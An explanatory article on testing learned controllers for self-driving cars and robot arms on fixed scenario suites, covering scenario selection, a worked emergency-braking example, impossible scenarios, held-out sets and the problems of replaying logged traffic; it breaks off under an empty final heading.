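# Testing a learned controller on a fixed set of scenarios: coverage, reproducibility and replay of logged state-action pairs

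## Controllers, scenarios and recorded runs

A learned controller is a program that turns observations into actions by a rule learned in training, usually stored as a neural network. An older kind of controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote. Learned controllers, which researchers call policies, steer cars from camera images, move robot arms and adjust antennas in telephone networks. Engineers commonly judge a learned controller by running it through a list of test situations, recording its observations and actions, and marking each run as a pass or a fail.

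Testers can often observe only a controller's inputs and outputs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls a system a black box when its inner workings are unknown or too complex to reason about, and includes networks with millions of parameters among the systems that need black-box testing. A buyer may not get the network at all. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes vendors who deliver a controller as a sealed program or a remote service, so the customer can only send it observations and see the actions it returns.

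### The loop between controller and world

Let t count time steps. At each step the world is in some state sₜ, the sensors turn that state into an observation oₜ, the controller π turns the observation into an action aₜ, and the action helps to settle the next state:

oₜ = h(sₜ),  aₜ = π(oₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, xₜ)

Here h stands for the sensors, f for the physics, and x for the disturbances: a pedestrian's next step, a gust, a speck of sensor noise. (A controller with memory takes a stretch of past observations as its input, which changes nothing below.)

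The state is everything that affects what happens next, and the observation is the part of it that reaches the controller, often inaccurately. A camera image does not show how much grip the road has, and a radar may read 40 m when the true gap is 39 m. GS and colleagues make a similar distinction between the action the controller returns and the action the machine carries out, since friction or a worn actuator can make them differ. A test can therefore involve four quantities, of which a careless log records only two.

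A controller's actions change the state, which affects its later inputs. A closed-loop test preserves this effect, so if the controller steers a car badly, the next image comes from the wrong place on the road. In an open-loop test, engineers feed the controller observations from an earlier drive and compare its outputs with the recorded actions. Those outputs don't affect the observations it receives next.

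Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different impressions of the same error. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) shows that a constant steering error moves a car sideways by v²T²/(2L) times the error in radians, where v is speed, L is wheelbase and T is duration. The paper's simulated car travels at 8.94 m/s and has a wheelbase of 3.005 m. A one-degree error puts it 0.23 m off its line after one second and 0.93 m off after two, which is more than the 0.67 m it has to spare on each side of its lane. An open-loop comparison would record the one-degree error but not the sideways drift that results from it.

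### Scenarios and the operational domain

A scenario specifies a starting state, the surroundings and a course of events in which the controller runs. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Vocabulary* (2022) describes a scenario as a sequence of scenes, each a snapshot of everything present. In the standard's example, a pedestrian steps into the street as the tested car approaches at a pre-set speed, and the car should slow to a stop and wait until the pedestrian has crossed.

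A fair scenario falls within the controller's operational domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. A motorway scenario, for example, is not a fair test of a parking system. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, reported that the draft rules required manufacturers to describe the domain by its geographic limits, roads, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

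### From a trace to a verdict

The record of a run is called its trace. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin write it as alternating observations and actions, (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ), with a typical time step of 0.05 seconds. At that rate, two minutes of driving produces 2,400 observation-action pairs.

A verdict is the pass or fail that a stated rule assigns to a trace. Ghalan and colleagues use a simple rule under which a lap fails if any part of the car ever leaves the lane. Each of their test cases consists of one controller, one weather or lighting condition and three laps. Osikowicz and colleagues check eleven requirements in one of their two simulators, including requirements on collisions, red lights and blocking other vehicles. A verdict is much less detailed than its trace. If a car takes slightly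 different paths in two runs but goes through a red light in both, the traces differ but the verdict is the same.

Engineers who want an unambiguous rule write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how signals behave over time. Corso and colleagues give an example from aircraft collision avoidance, in which two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. A program can also use the formula to compute a run's margin, called robustness in the literature. The margin is large when the run never came near a violation, small when it only just passed, and negative when it failed. Two controllers that pass the same scenarios can have very different margins.

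A controller that stops at the first step breaks no safety limit, so a test that checks only those limits would pass it. GS and colleagues therefore count a run as failed if the controller misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. Because no finite recording can show that a car would never have reached its goal, the test can set a deadline for reaching it.

Corso and colleagues apply the rule to the sequence of true states, while Osikowicz and colleagues apply it to the trace of observations and actions. The two can coincide in a simulator that logs everything, but they may differ on a road, where noisy distance readings alone cannot show whether the true distance stayed above zero.

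### Why testers keep a fixed list

A fixed suite is a frozen, versioned list of scenarios on which testers run one controller after another. Most runs take place in simulation, because exhaustive testing on real roads is costly, impractical and dangerous (Ničković, 2026, *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*), and a simulator can stage a child running out from between parked cars as often as needed. Bench2Drive, a public driving suite, has 220 routes of about 150 m, each built around a single dangerous event such as a loss of grip or a pedestrian stepping out.

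Keeping the list of scenarios fixed makes controller versions comparable. If last month's controller passed scenario 17 and this month's fails it, the new training is the likely cause, because the road, traffic and weather were the same both times. If the scenarios were newly drawn for each test, an engineer would first have to check whether the new ones were harder.

Regulators also use fixed lists of scenarios. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, March 2026) lays down test scenarios for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself through a car park at no more than 30 km/h. One scenario requires the car to stop before the smallest person or object that its manufacturer says it can detect, and to drive on once the way is clear. The regulation names eight places to put the object, including behind a curve and near the top of a downward ramp. Tests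 can still vary between systems, because the manufacturer selects the scenarios that fit the system's operational domain, and the approval authority sets the pass criteria and may demand more runs.

How much a table of passes is worth depends on three questions.

- **Would a rerun agree?** The comparison of versions assumes so, yet Osikowicz and colleagues found that 43.6% of their scenarios in the simulator CARLA were flaky, meaning that the verdict changed between reruns of the same controller.
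- **Does the log support the verdict?** An auditor who was not there has only the recorded run and the rule, and the record may lack the very quantity that the rule is about.
- **What can anyone infer from a pass about conditions that nobody tested?** In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a learned car controller came through a braking test from 1,000 starting conditions without a crash. A mathematical analysis of the same network then turned up 11,059 regions of input in which it broke the conditions of a safety proof. Simulations with one representative input from each region produced 4,852 crashes.

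### A braking controller and 36 scenarios

A small constructed example makes these questions concrete. A car approaches a stationary obstacle, and a learned controller works the brake. The model follows one that Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, use for an emergency braking system. They describe the situation by the gap d to the obstacle and the speed v, and every 0.05 seconds they update both:

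new d = d − 0.05 v,  new v = v − 0.05 a

where a is the deceleration. The example adds road friction μ and sets a = b × μ × 9.81 m/s², with b the brake command between 0 (off) and 1 (full). That is cruder than a real tyre, which delivers the braking force the driver asks for until it starts to slide, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

The suite combines four initial speeds (10, 15, 20 and 25 m/s), three initial gaps (40, 60 and 80 m) and three values of friction (0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, from slippery to dry), which gives 36 scenarios. A run passes if the car stops within 30 seconds and the gap stays above zero.

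The controller observes the gap and the speed, both exactly. It does not observe the friction. A formula can stand in for the trained network:

b = v² / (17.66 × (d − 5)), capped at 1, and b = 1 once the gap is 5 m or less

On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.9, this command stops the car 5 m short of the obstacle (17.66 is 2 × 0.9 × 9.81). A network might learn this kind of rule from dry-road driving alone.

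Take the scenario with a speed of 20 m/s, a gap of 60 m and friction 0.7, next to its neighbour with friction 0.4:

| Time (s) | Gap, μ = 0.7 (m) | Speed (m/s) | Brake | Gap, μ = 0.4 (m) | Speed (m/s) | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 60.00 | 20.00 | 0.412 | 60.00 | 20.00 | 0.412 |
| 0.05 | 59.00 | 19.86 | 0.414 | 59.00 | 19.92 | 0.416 |
| 0.10 | 58.01 | 19.72 | 0.415 | 58.00 | 19.84 | 0.420 |
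| 0.15 | 57.02 | 19.57 | 0.417 | 57.01 | 19.76 | 0.425 |

In the top row, the states differ because the friction differs, but the observations are identical, so the actions must be too. One step later, the car on the slippery road has lost less speed, and the controller observes this and brakes a little harder. The closed loop thus corrects for an error whose cause the controller cannot observe. At friction 0.7, the correction is enough, and the car stops between four and five metres short of the obstacle. At 0.4, it comes too late. When the brake command reaches 1, the car is about 16 m from the obstacle and still travelling at 14 m/s, a speed from which it needs 25 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s. Full braking from the start would have stopped it in under 52 m.

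The stand-in controller passes 27 scenarios in the suite and fails nine. Five of the nine failures are in scenarios that no controller could pass. On the slippery road (friction 0.4), these are 25 m/s from every gap and 20 m/s from 40 m, and at friction 0.7, 25 m/s from 40 m. These scenarios are still useful because a recorded pass in any of them would point to a fault in the simulator or the log. One of them, 25 m/s from 80 m at friction 0.4, is impossible only because of the simulator's time step. By the textbook formula v²/(2μg), where g is gravity, the car stops in 79.6 m, just inside the gap. In the simulation it needs 80.3 m, because each step moves the car at the speed it had when the step began. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, full braking would pass.

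The other four failures are due to the controller, and all occur on the slippery road, at 15 m/s from 40 m and 60 m and at 20 m/s from 60 m and 80 m. At 15 m/s from 60 m, the car overshoots by only about a third of a metre. The suite has no scenario with friction between 0.4, where the car from the table crashes, and 0.7, where it stops with metres to spare.

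## How the scenarios of a fixed suite are chosen

The braking suite has no friction values between 0.4 and 0.7 because its designer picked only three. Anyone who assembles a fixed suite first chooses which situations to include and then the numbers that define each one.

### From an operational domain to a runnable test

Choosing scenarios starts from a description of the operational domain. PEGASUS, a German research project on automated driving, divided such descriptions into six layers. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) lists these as the shape of the road, its signs and rules, temporary changes to it, everything that moves, conditions such as the weather, and digital information. A tester who goes through the layers one at a time is less likely to forget something like roadworks, which count as a temporary change. ISO standards 34501 to 34505 cover related topics for the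 whole industry, from vocabulary and the description of operational domains to the generation of test cases.

PEGASUS also introduced three levels of scenario description, which ISO 34502 has since adopted. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defines them using the example of a car that follows a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, as in the previous sentence. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, such as the lane widths, the radius of the curve and the positions of the two vehicles, and gives each a range. It can also state how likely the values are and how they depend on one another. For example, because the car follows the truck, the truck must be further along the road. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every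 parameter, and is the only kind that can be run. To turn it into a test case, the tester adds the expected behaviour and the equipment for the test.

In the braking example, the functional scenario is a car approaching a stationary obstacle on a straight road. The logical scenario sets ranges of 10 to 25 m/s for the initial speed, 40 to 80 m for the gap and 0.4 to 0.9 for the friction. One concrete scenario has an initial speed of 20 m/s, a gap of 60 m and a friction of 0.7. Adding the suite's pass rule makes it a test case.

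Each step towards a concrete scenario can leave cases out. If the description specifies "a straight road", no choice of speed, gap and friction will produce a bend. A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones, so the tester has to choose among them. Menzel and colleagues mention some established methods. A tester can divide a range into classes within which the controller should behave alike and take one value from each, test the ends of the range, and combine the chosen values systematically. Menzel and colleagues add that these methods produce tests in an orderly way but provide no way to judge whether the tests cover enough.

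### Where the situations come from

Hazard analysis starts with a harm and works backwards to its possible causes. ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise without any part failing, such as low sun blinding a camera. Developers who follow the standard try to cover as many known hazardous scenarios as they can. One method for finding these scenarios is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), in which engineers ask, for each command a controller can give, when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong moment or stop it too soon.

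When engineers apply STPA to the brake, they ask when braking would be dangerous. One answer is when the road is clear and another car is close behind, so the tested car should keep going. The 36-scenario suite has no such scenario. Every scenario in it has an obstacle in the road, so a controller that brakes fully at every step would pass all 31 scenarios that any controller can pass. Engineers can do this analysis before the controller exists and without any data, but they find only the dangers they think of.

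Crash records can help in choosing scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo prepared its driverless taxi service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The team combined types of road user, manoeuvre and road feature into a list of possible conflicts, then checked the list against US crash databases to make sure it included every known type of crash. These databases contain little detail about how people were moving just before the impact, and some types of collision often go unreported, so the team also used video and sensor data from ordinary drivers' cars, which include near misses. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) reports tests of Waymo's driving system in reconstructions of fatal collisions. Even with better reporting, crash records would mostly contain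 the mistakes of human drivers, and a learned controller may fail where people rarely do.

Driving logs supply realistic combinations of speeds and distances that would be hard to invent by hand. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) extracted concrete scenarios from recordings of highway traffic to match a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, and *DriveE2E* (2025) rebuilt in CARLA traffic that roadside sensors had recorded at junctions. However, logs contain few dangerous situations. Conflicts that call for an emergency manoeuvre were so rare in Waymo's logs that Kusano and colleagues looked for situations that might lead to one. They found that crowds of more than 20 pedestrians within a ten-second window were 50 times more likely in San Francisco than in the Phoenix suburbs where the service already ran, so they added scenarios in which a pedestrian suddenly breaks out of a crowd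 into the car's path.

To find out what Waymo's combination of sources had missed, Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation suggested that the car would otherwise have been in a collision. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them, about a quarter, and 46 of those 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways that the team had not foreseen. Waymo had a great deal of data and had searched thoroughly by the standards of the field, so a smaller project would probably miss more.

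### Grids, scenario languages and search

The simplest way to fill a logical scenario is with a grid of parameter values, as in the braking suite. *WZPlanner* (2026), a study of driving through roadworks, ran 76 scenarios in each of three conditions (clear day, foggy dusk and stormy night), for a total of 228 runs per controller. A grid spaces its points evenly, and anyone can see where they lie. But it can become too large, since ten values for each of six parameters make a million scenarios. Kusano and colleagues chose representative scenarios instead. They reason that when a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, it hardly matters whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five, but parked vehicles that hide the car matter a good deal.

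A scenario language lets the tester write the logical scenario as a program. In Scenic, for example, a short program might describe a badly parked car that pulls into the lane, with random positions and speeds. Each draw from the program gives a concrete scenario, so a few lines can yield thousands of different tests, though the program varies only what its writer chose to vary. In *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI*, Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues (2021) used Scenic to test the open-source driving system Apollo. They wrote ten programs from driving situations in a report by the US road safety agency NHTSA.

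Earlier results can guide the choice of parameter values. In an automated search for failures, called falsification, a program selects parameter values, a simulator runs the scenario, and a monitor scores the trace against the rules. *Falsification of Driving Systems*, part of the documentation for the Scenic-based tool ScenicRules, distinguishes searches that use each score to choose the next values from methods that ignore the scores, such as random draws.

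Viswanadha and colleagues compared a search that learns from its scores with a method that spreads its points evenly, giving each about 30 minutes per program. In a scenario where an oncoming car strays into Apollo's lane, Apollo broke the minimum-distance rule in 30 of 76 runs with even spreading and in 47 of 53 with the search. Every point of the parameter space lay within about 0.9 units of a tested one with even spreading, but only within about 50 with the search, which kept testing a region where it had found violations. Over all the programs, the search did not find significantly more violations than even spreading, perhaps because it had too few runs to learn much from. Some failures came from a software fault unrelated to driving, in which Apollo failed to request a route and barely moved, so saving those runs would not have added hard scenarios to the suite.

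### Failures found by search belong to one controller

Suppose an engineer runs a search against the stand-in braking controller and builds a new suite from the four failures that the controller could have avoided, all at 15 or 20 m/s on the slippery road. A second controller, trained only at speeds up to 22 m/s, brakes fully from the start below that speed and does not brake at all above it. On the new suite, the stand-in passes none of the four scenarios and the second controller passes all of them. On the original grid, the stand-in passes 27 scenarios and the second controller passes 26. The new suite makes the second controller look perfect because it includes no scenarios at 25 m/s, where that controller hits every obstacle.

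Real controllers also differ in where they fail. In the doctoral thesis *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, Ali converted more than 32,000 road scenarios from an existing benchmark for use in other simulators and found that passes and failures differed substantially between driving models. The simulator changed too, so the models may not account for all of the difference. Ali also used one model's behaviour to decide which roads to test first, and that order carried over only partly to another model.

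In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a suite of 2,178 robot-arm scenarios entirely from failures that real controllers produced. They had six models attempt household tasks in a simulator, used a video-reading AI model to find the moment at which each attempt went wrong, and saved the simulator's state around that moment. Each test starts from a saved state, perhaps with a bowl knocked aside, and checks whether the controller can still finish the task. The scenarios are realistic in a way that a designer's perturbations would not be, because a controller got itself into each state. But most of the models they then tested come from the same families as the six that supplied the failures. A new kind of controller might seldom get into these states and might have trouble with others that the suite does not contain.

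When a scenario is included because a controller failed on it, testers can record which controller it was and report such scenarios separately from the rest. They can also search for failures with several dissimilar controllers, so that the choice of scenarios doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them.

### How three suites chose their scenarios

Bench2Drive, a public driving suite, has 220 routes, five for each of 44 types of situation, set in varied towns and weather. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) designed it with routes of about 150 m because scores on long routes vary a great deal. By comparison, the simulator's official validation set has 20 routes averaging 12.4 km, according to *PlanT 2.0* (2025). An early crash on a route that long can end the run before the car reaches the later situations, whereas a crash on a short route affects the result for only one.

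Each scenario type has five routes, so rare events count as much as common ones, and the overall pass rate does not estimate how often a car would fail in traffic. The equal division does let testers compare types. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) found that largely the same types were hard for many controllers: accident scenes and roadworks, junctions without signals, leaving a parking space, and giving way to emergency vehicles. With only five routes per type, though, one changed verdict moves a type's pass rate by 20 percentage points.

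LIBERO, a suite for simulated robot arms, has less variety than its number of runs suggests. Its most used part has 40 tasks, such as putting a can of soup into a basket, and runs each from 50 fixed initial states, for a total of 2,000 runs. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) measured how much the object's starting position varies in the ten tasks that involve picking up a named object. In six tasks the object starts in the same place in all 50 states, and in the other four its position varies by at most 1.9 cm. All of these positions are within 4.8 mm of starting positions in the training demonstrations. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) points out that the instruction, the objects and the goal are also typically the same as in training.

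*HINT-WAM* (2026) tested a controller on a larger LIBERO set of 90 tasks, found that it succeeded on 78.88% of the fixed placements and 80.94% of random ones, and concluded that it had not memorised the test positions. This need not contradict the earlier finding. A controller may perform well across a small patch of table without having memorised any one point on it, and random placements drawn from that patch would not show whether it also performs well elsewhere. Ide and colleagues moved the object 4 to 12 cm, beyond the region from which LIBERO draws its positions. Two models that had each succeeded on about 98% of the standard states then succeeded on 22.1% and 89.5% of the moved placements that the researchers kept, so testing on fifty standard states had revealed little more about these models than testing on a handful would have.

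Waymo's suite for San Francisco and central Phoenix had over 13,000 scenarios in 2022. It covered one kind of event, in which another road user does something surprising and the car must brake or swerve. Kusano and colleagues started from the scenarios for the suburban service, dropped those with roundabouts, which the new area lacked, and added others for the new area's light rail crossings and double-parked lorries. Just under half of the scenarios involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Most came from recordings on a test track, sometimes with another road user's speed or position altered to make the situation more urgent.

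Waymo's system had to do at least as well as a simulated human driver, sober and with eyes on the road, in each of 35 groups of scenarios. A scenario contributes little to this standard if the simulated human always avoids a crash or never can. Kusano and colleagues therefore varied the simulated human's reaction time, checked whether its failure rate in each group changed significantly, and collected more scenarios for groups where it did not. The check uses none of the tested software's results, so the software's weaknesses cannot bias the selection. In the braking suite, the same reasoning would remove some of the nine scenarios at 10 m/s, in which full braking leaves at least 27 m to spare. Selecting scenarios this way can miss cases where a learned controller crashes but any attentive person would stop in time, and Waymo relied on other methods to catch those.

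In April 2026, the company gave a similar account of the method in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2026), a version published by the engineering society SAE. In June, Waymo (2026) announced ReD, a newer simulated human that also anticipates trouble before a conflict begins and chooses between braking and swerving. A model that slows down early may avoid a collision that the older model never could. Changing the reference model can therefore change which scenarios belong in the suite.

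### Scenarios that no controller can pass

A car that brakes fully needs v²/(2μg) metres to stop, and in four of the 36 braking scenarios that distance exceeds the gap:

| Speed (m/s) | Friction | Stopping distance (m) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 51.0 | 40 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 79.6 | 40 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 79.6 | 60 |
| 25 | 0.7 | 45.5 | 40 |

The formula is not a sufficient check because it misses the fifth impossible scenario, which is impossible only because of the simulator's time step. The stand-in controller scores 27 out of 36, or 75%, if the five impossible scenarios are left unmarked, and 27 out of 31, or 87%, if they are marked and excluded. More importantly, even the best possible controller would score only 86% on the unmarked suite, and its engineers might spend months trying to fix the remaining 14%.

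Few scenarios have a formula that shows whether they can be passed. Viswanadha and colleagues remark that it is usually difficult to work out in advance even which parameter values will give a valid simulation. The practical substitute is to find a controller or person that has passed the scenario. Jia and colleagues had an expert driving program, with access to the simulator's true state, that could solve all 44 types of situation in Bench2Drive. This is good evidence that each type can be solved, but weaker evidence that each route can be. It is weaker still as evidence that a controller with only camera images could pass, since it may not be able to see a pedestrian behind a van in time.

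Ide and colleagues used another robot model as their witness. Out of 50 combinations of task and new placement, they kept the 27 in which this model succeeded at least 75% of the time. A witness's success proves that a scenario is solvable, but it can also fail on solvable scenarios, so the 23 discarded combinations may include some that a better controller would manage. The researchers repeated the selection with other models as witnesses and with thresholds of 50% and 90%, and no tested model ever did better on the moved placements than on the standard ones. Their finding that the standard states are easier therefore doesn't depend on the choice of witness. Losing solvable scenarios matters more in a suite meant to last. With the stand-in controller as witness, the braking suite would lose all nine of its failed scenarios, including the four solvable ones on the slippery road.

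LIBERO-Recover defines a recoverable failure as a saved state from which some sequence of actions still reaches the goal. People operating the robot by hand recovered from 413 failure scenarios, but Liu and colleagues used those recoveries as training data and rightly kept the scenarios out of the test set. At the hardest of the four difficulty levels in the LIBERO-100 group of tasks, all six tested models scored zero, so we can't tell from the scores whether a scenario is very hard or impossible.

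Labelling scenarios is safer than deleting them. Testers can label each one as passed at least once, shown to be impossible, or unresolved. They can leave the impossible scenarios out of the score but still run them to check the simulator, and they can keep the unresolved ones visible until testing with a better controller resolves them.

### Freezing the list, and the cost of changing it

The version number of a frozen suite needs to cover the scoring rules and the software that connects a controller to the suite, as well as the scenario files. Bench2Drive has two scoring rules that treat slow driving differently, and *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that the same model gets systematically higher driving scores under one than under the other. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's default setup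 can replace a model's own steering with an angle towards the next route point, and that the benchmark's comfort score mostly measured how long the car stood still. Maintainers ought to correct such faults, but scores from before and after a correction come from different tests.

Adding scenarios causes a similar problem. If the braking suite gained a fourth friction value of 0.5, it would grow by 12 scenarios, three of them impossible. A new controller's result on 48 scenarios would not be comparable with last year's result on 36, so somebody would have to rerun the old controller. That takes computing time, and it may be impossible if the old controller was a vendor's remote service that no longer exists. Testers can instead compare controllers only on the scenarios they share. *WZPlanner* did this for its main comparison, which used the 211 of 228 runs that had valid results for all four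 controllers when the researchers froze the data. It did not exclude any run for bad driving. Without that rule, a tester could raise a controller's score by dropping the scenarios it did badly on after seeing the results.

Waymo accepted the drawbacks of a fixed list in order to compare releases, which Kusano and colleagues say is difficult if a search picks new scenarios each time. In one comparison, simulated collisions had increased in a group of scenarios where a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. The engineers reviewed the runs and found that the new software braked earlier and harder, while the old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. They judged the new behaviour more cautious and, since the software still met the pass mark, released it. The fixed list let them trace the difference to the software, but they still had to judge whether it was an improvement.

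Engineers who repeatedly tune a controller on the same scenarios end up fitting it to them, so testers hold some scenarios back. In *Harness VLA* (2026), a robot system explores each LIBERO task from one random seed and is then scored on ten others. *ReasonPlan* (2025) is less strict. It compares design variants on ten of Bench2Drive's 220 official routes, so those ten are no longer unseen when the full suite is run.

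Holding back seeds achieves little if all the seeds produce nearly the same situation, as they can in LIBERO. If the designers of the braking suite hold back a random quarter of its 36 scenarios, nearly every hidden scenario closely resembles one the engineers have seen. A better division holds back all the scenarios on the slippery road. The stand-in controller then passes all 23 of the solvable scenarios that remain, but only four of the eight solvable ones that are hidden.

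## Replaying recorded traffic around a controller that drives differently

The braking suite contains one stationary obstacle. Most driving suites include other road users, whose movements the designer also has to specify. The easiest way to do this is to copy what real road users did. A car that records its surroundings as it drives produces a log of its own path and the paths of road users around it. nuPlan, a public collection of such logs with its own simulation software, holds 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore.

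### From a driving log to a closed-loop test

To turn a log into a closed-loop test, the simulator loads the recorded state at a chosen moment and lets the controller drive the tested car from there. After each action, the simulator moves the tested car accordingly and places every other road user at the position logged for that time.

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024) describes three ways to run a nuPlan scenario. In the open-loop test, the tested car follows its recorded path. In the closed-loop non-reactive mode, the controller drives the car and all other road users follow the log. In the closed-loop reactive mode, simulated drivers control the other vehicles, but pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements because their behaviour is hard to model.

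Log replay is realistic if the tested car repeats the recorded drive exactly, because everyone else does what they really did. It can become unrealistic when the tested car drives differently. Suppose the recorded driver held 15 m/s for five seconds, with another car 20 m behind at the same speed, and then both slowed for a junction. A learned controller starts from the same state but immediately slows at a gentle 2 m/s². After t seconds it is t² metres behind the recorded driver's position, so the gap to the replayed car behind it has shrunk by t² metres.

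| Time (s) | Speed of tested car (m/s) | Gap to replayed follower (m) | Gap to follower that brakes (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 13 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 11 | 16 | 17 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| 4.47 | 6.1 | 0 | 12.1 |

The replayed car hits the tested car after about 4.5 seconds, with a speed difference of nearly 9 m/s. The last column shows a follower that reacts after one second, brakes just as gently, and stops 5 m behind the tested car. If the suite fails every run that contains a collision, the controller fails this scenario for slowing down early.

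*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye et al., 2021) describes this problem and notes that even slight braking can cause it. Log replay can also make a test too easy. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) points out that a controller can wait passively for the gap that the recorded driver merged into. That gap is bound to open in the replay, so the controller never has to negotiate for space.

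### Traffic that follows a rule

The usual rule for reactive traffic is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its own speed v, the gap g to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed Δv:

a = a_max × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/g)²]

s* = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / (2√(a_max × b)))

Here v₀ is the driver's desired speed and s* is the desired gap. The other symbols are settings. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a minimum gap s₀ of 2.5 m, a time headway T of 1.2 s, a maximum acceleration a_max of 2 m/s² and a comfortable deceleration b of 3 m/s².

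With these settings, the desired gap for a follower at 15 m/s is 20.5 m. In the example the gap is 20 m, so if 15 m/s is also the follower's desired speed, it brakes at about 2.1 m/s² from the start, before the car in front has slowed. Real drivers often keep a smaller gap than the formula gives, so Li and colleagues let two recorded vehicles ignore each other as long as both are within a metre of their logged positions.

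IDM controls only speed. In nuPlan, its cars stay on the centre line of their lane, so they cannot swerve, change lanes or edge round an obstacle. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows a junction where an IDM car keeps to its line and cuts into the tested car's path, and another car takes the right of way without giving any room. In the paper's eight-second simulations, the rate of collisions involving the tested car was 2.33% with IDM traffic and 1.53% with log replay, so reactive traffic does not always lead to fewer collisions than a recording.

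Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that IDM traffic may also give an unfair advantage to a controller that itself uses IDM, because the behavior of the surrounding cars matches its assumptions. The IDM controller's score rose from 0.73 with log replay to 0.76 with IDM traffic, while the score of UrbanDriver, a learned controller, fell from 0.68 to 0.67. These changes are small, and the four controllers tested ranked in the same order in both modes.

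### Traffic that a network learned from recordings

Engineers can train a network on driving logs to move the other cars, instead of writing a rule. Bergamini and colleagues trained one on 1,000 hours of driving. To test whether it reacted to other cars, they placed a stationary car in front of a moving one. The moving car avoided a collision in 97% of scenes when the network controlled it, and in none when it replayed its log. But when the tested car followed its recorded path exactly, the simulated cars were still on average 2.99 m from their recorded positions after five seconds.

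The learned traffic also exposed a fault in a driving controller trained to imitate people. The controller had learned to use other cars' movement as a cue for its own actions. Log replay tends to hide this fault because the recorded cars still give the cue at the right time, whatever the controller does.

Peng and colleagues replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with a diffusion model, a network that generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. To save computation, only the cars most likely to interact with the tested car react, and the rest follow the log. On a set of difficult scenarios, the change of traffic reversed the order of some well-known controllers (scores out of 100):

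| What drives the tested car | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded human path | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the new benchmark is fairer and shows the strengths of learned controllers better. But Diffusion-Planner and the new traffic model are both diffusion models with the same type of network, so learned traffic may favour learned controllers just as IDM traffic favours IDM. RasterModel, an older learned controller, nevertheless scored slightly lower with the new traffic. The human path's higher score is better evidence of realism, but that path is fixed, so a simulated car that departs from the log can collide with it however well the person drove. This is the log-replay problem in reverse, and it favours traffic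 that stays close to the recording.

A traffic model can stay close to the recording and still react badly. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested reactions in 2,636 scenarios where the tested car departs from the log by turning another way, changing its position across the road or driving at a different speed. They selected departures that should force others to respond but that reasonable drivers could cope with. Log replay produced a collision in 83.46% of the scenarios. Because the scenarios were selected to require a response, this figure is not an estimate of how often replay fails in an ordinary suite.

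Six learned models then drove the surrounding cars. The best three caused about 0.14 collisions per scenario and the worst caused 0.62, compared with 0.98 for log replay. A model called MTR strayed further from the recordings than one called CTG in an ordinary realism test, yet caused less than a quarter as many collisions here. When a model called SMART controlled the tested car as well as the traffic, it caused 0.0125 collisions per scenario, against 0.1419 when the tested car departed from the log. The deliberately awkward paths account for some of that difference. The rest probably comes from coordination, since one model chooses every car's moves, which it can't do when someone else's controller drives the tested car.

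The tested car in ReactSim-Bench follows a prepared path and doesn't try to avoid crashes, so a good controller might avoid some of these collisions. But a tester who uses such traffic still has to work out whether the controller or the network driving the traffic caused each crash.

### The same drives with replayed and reactive traffic

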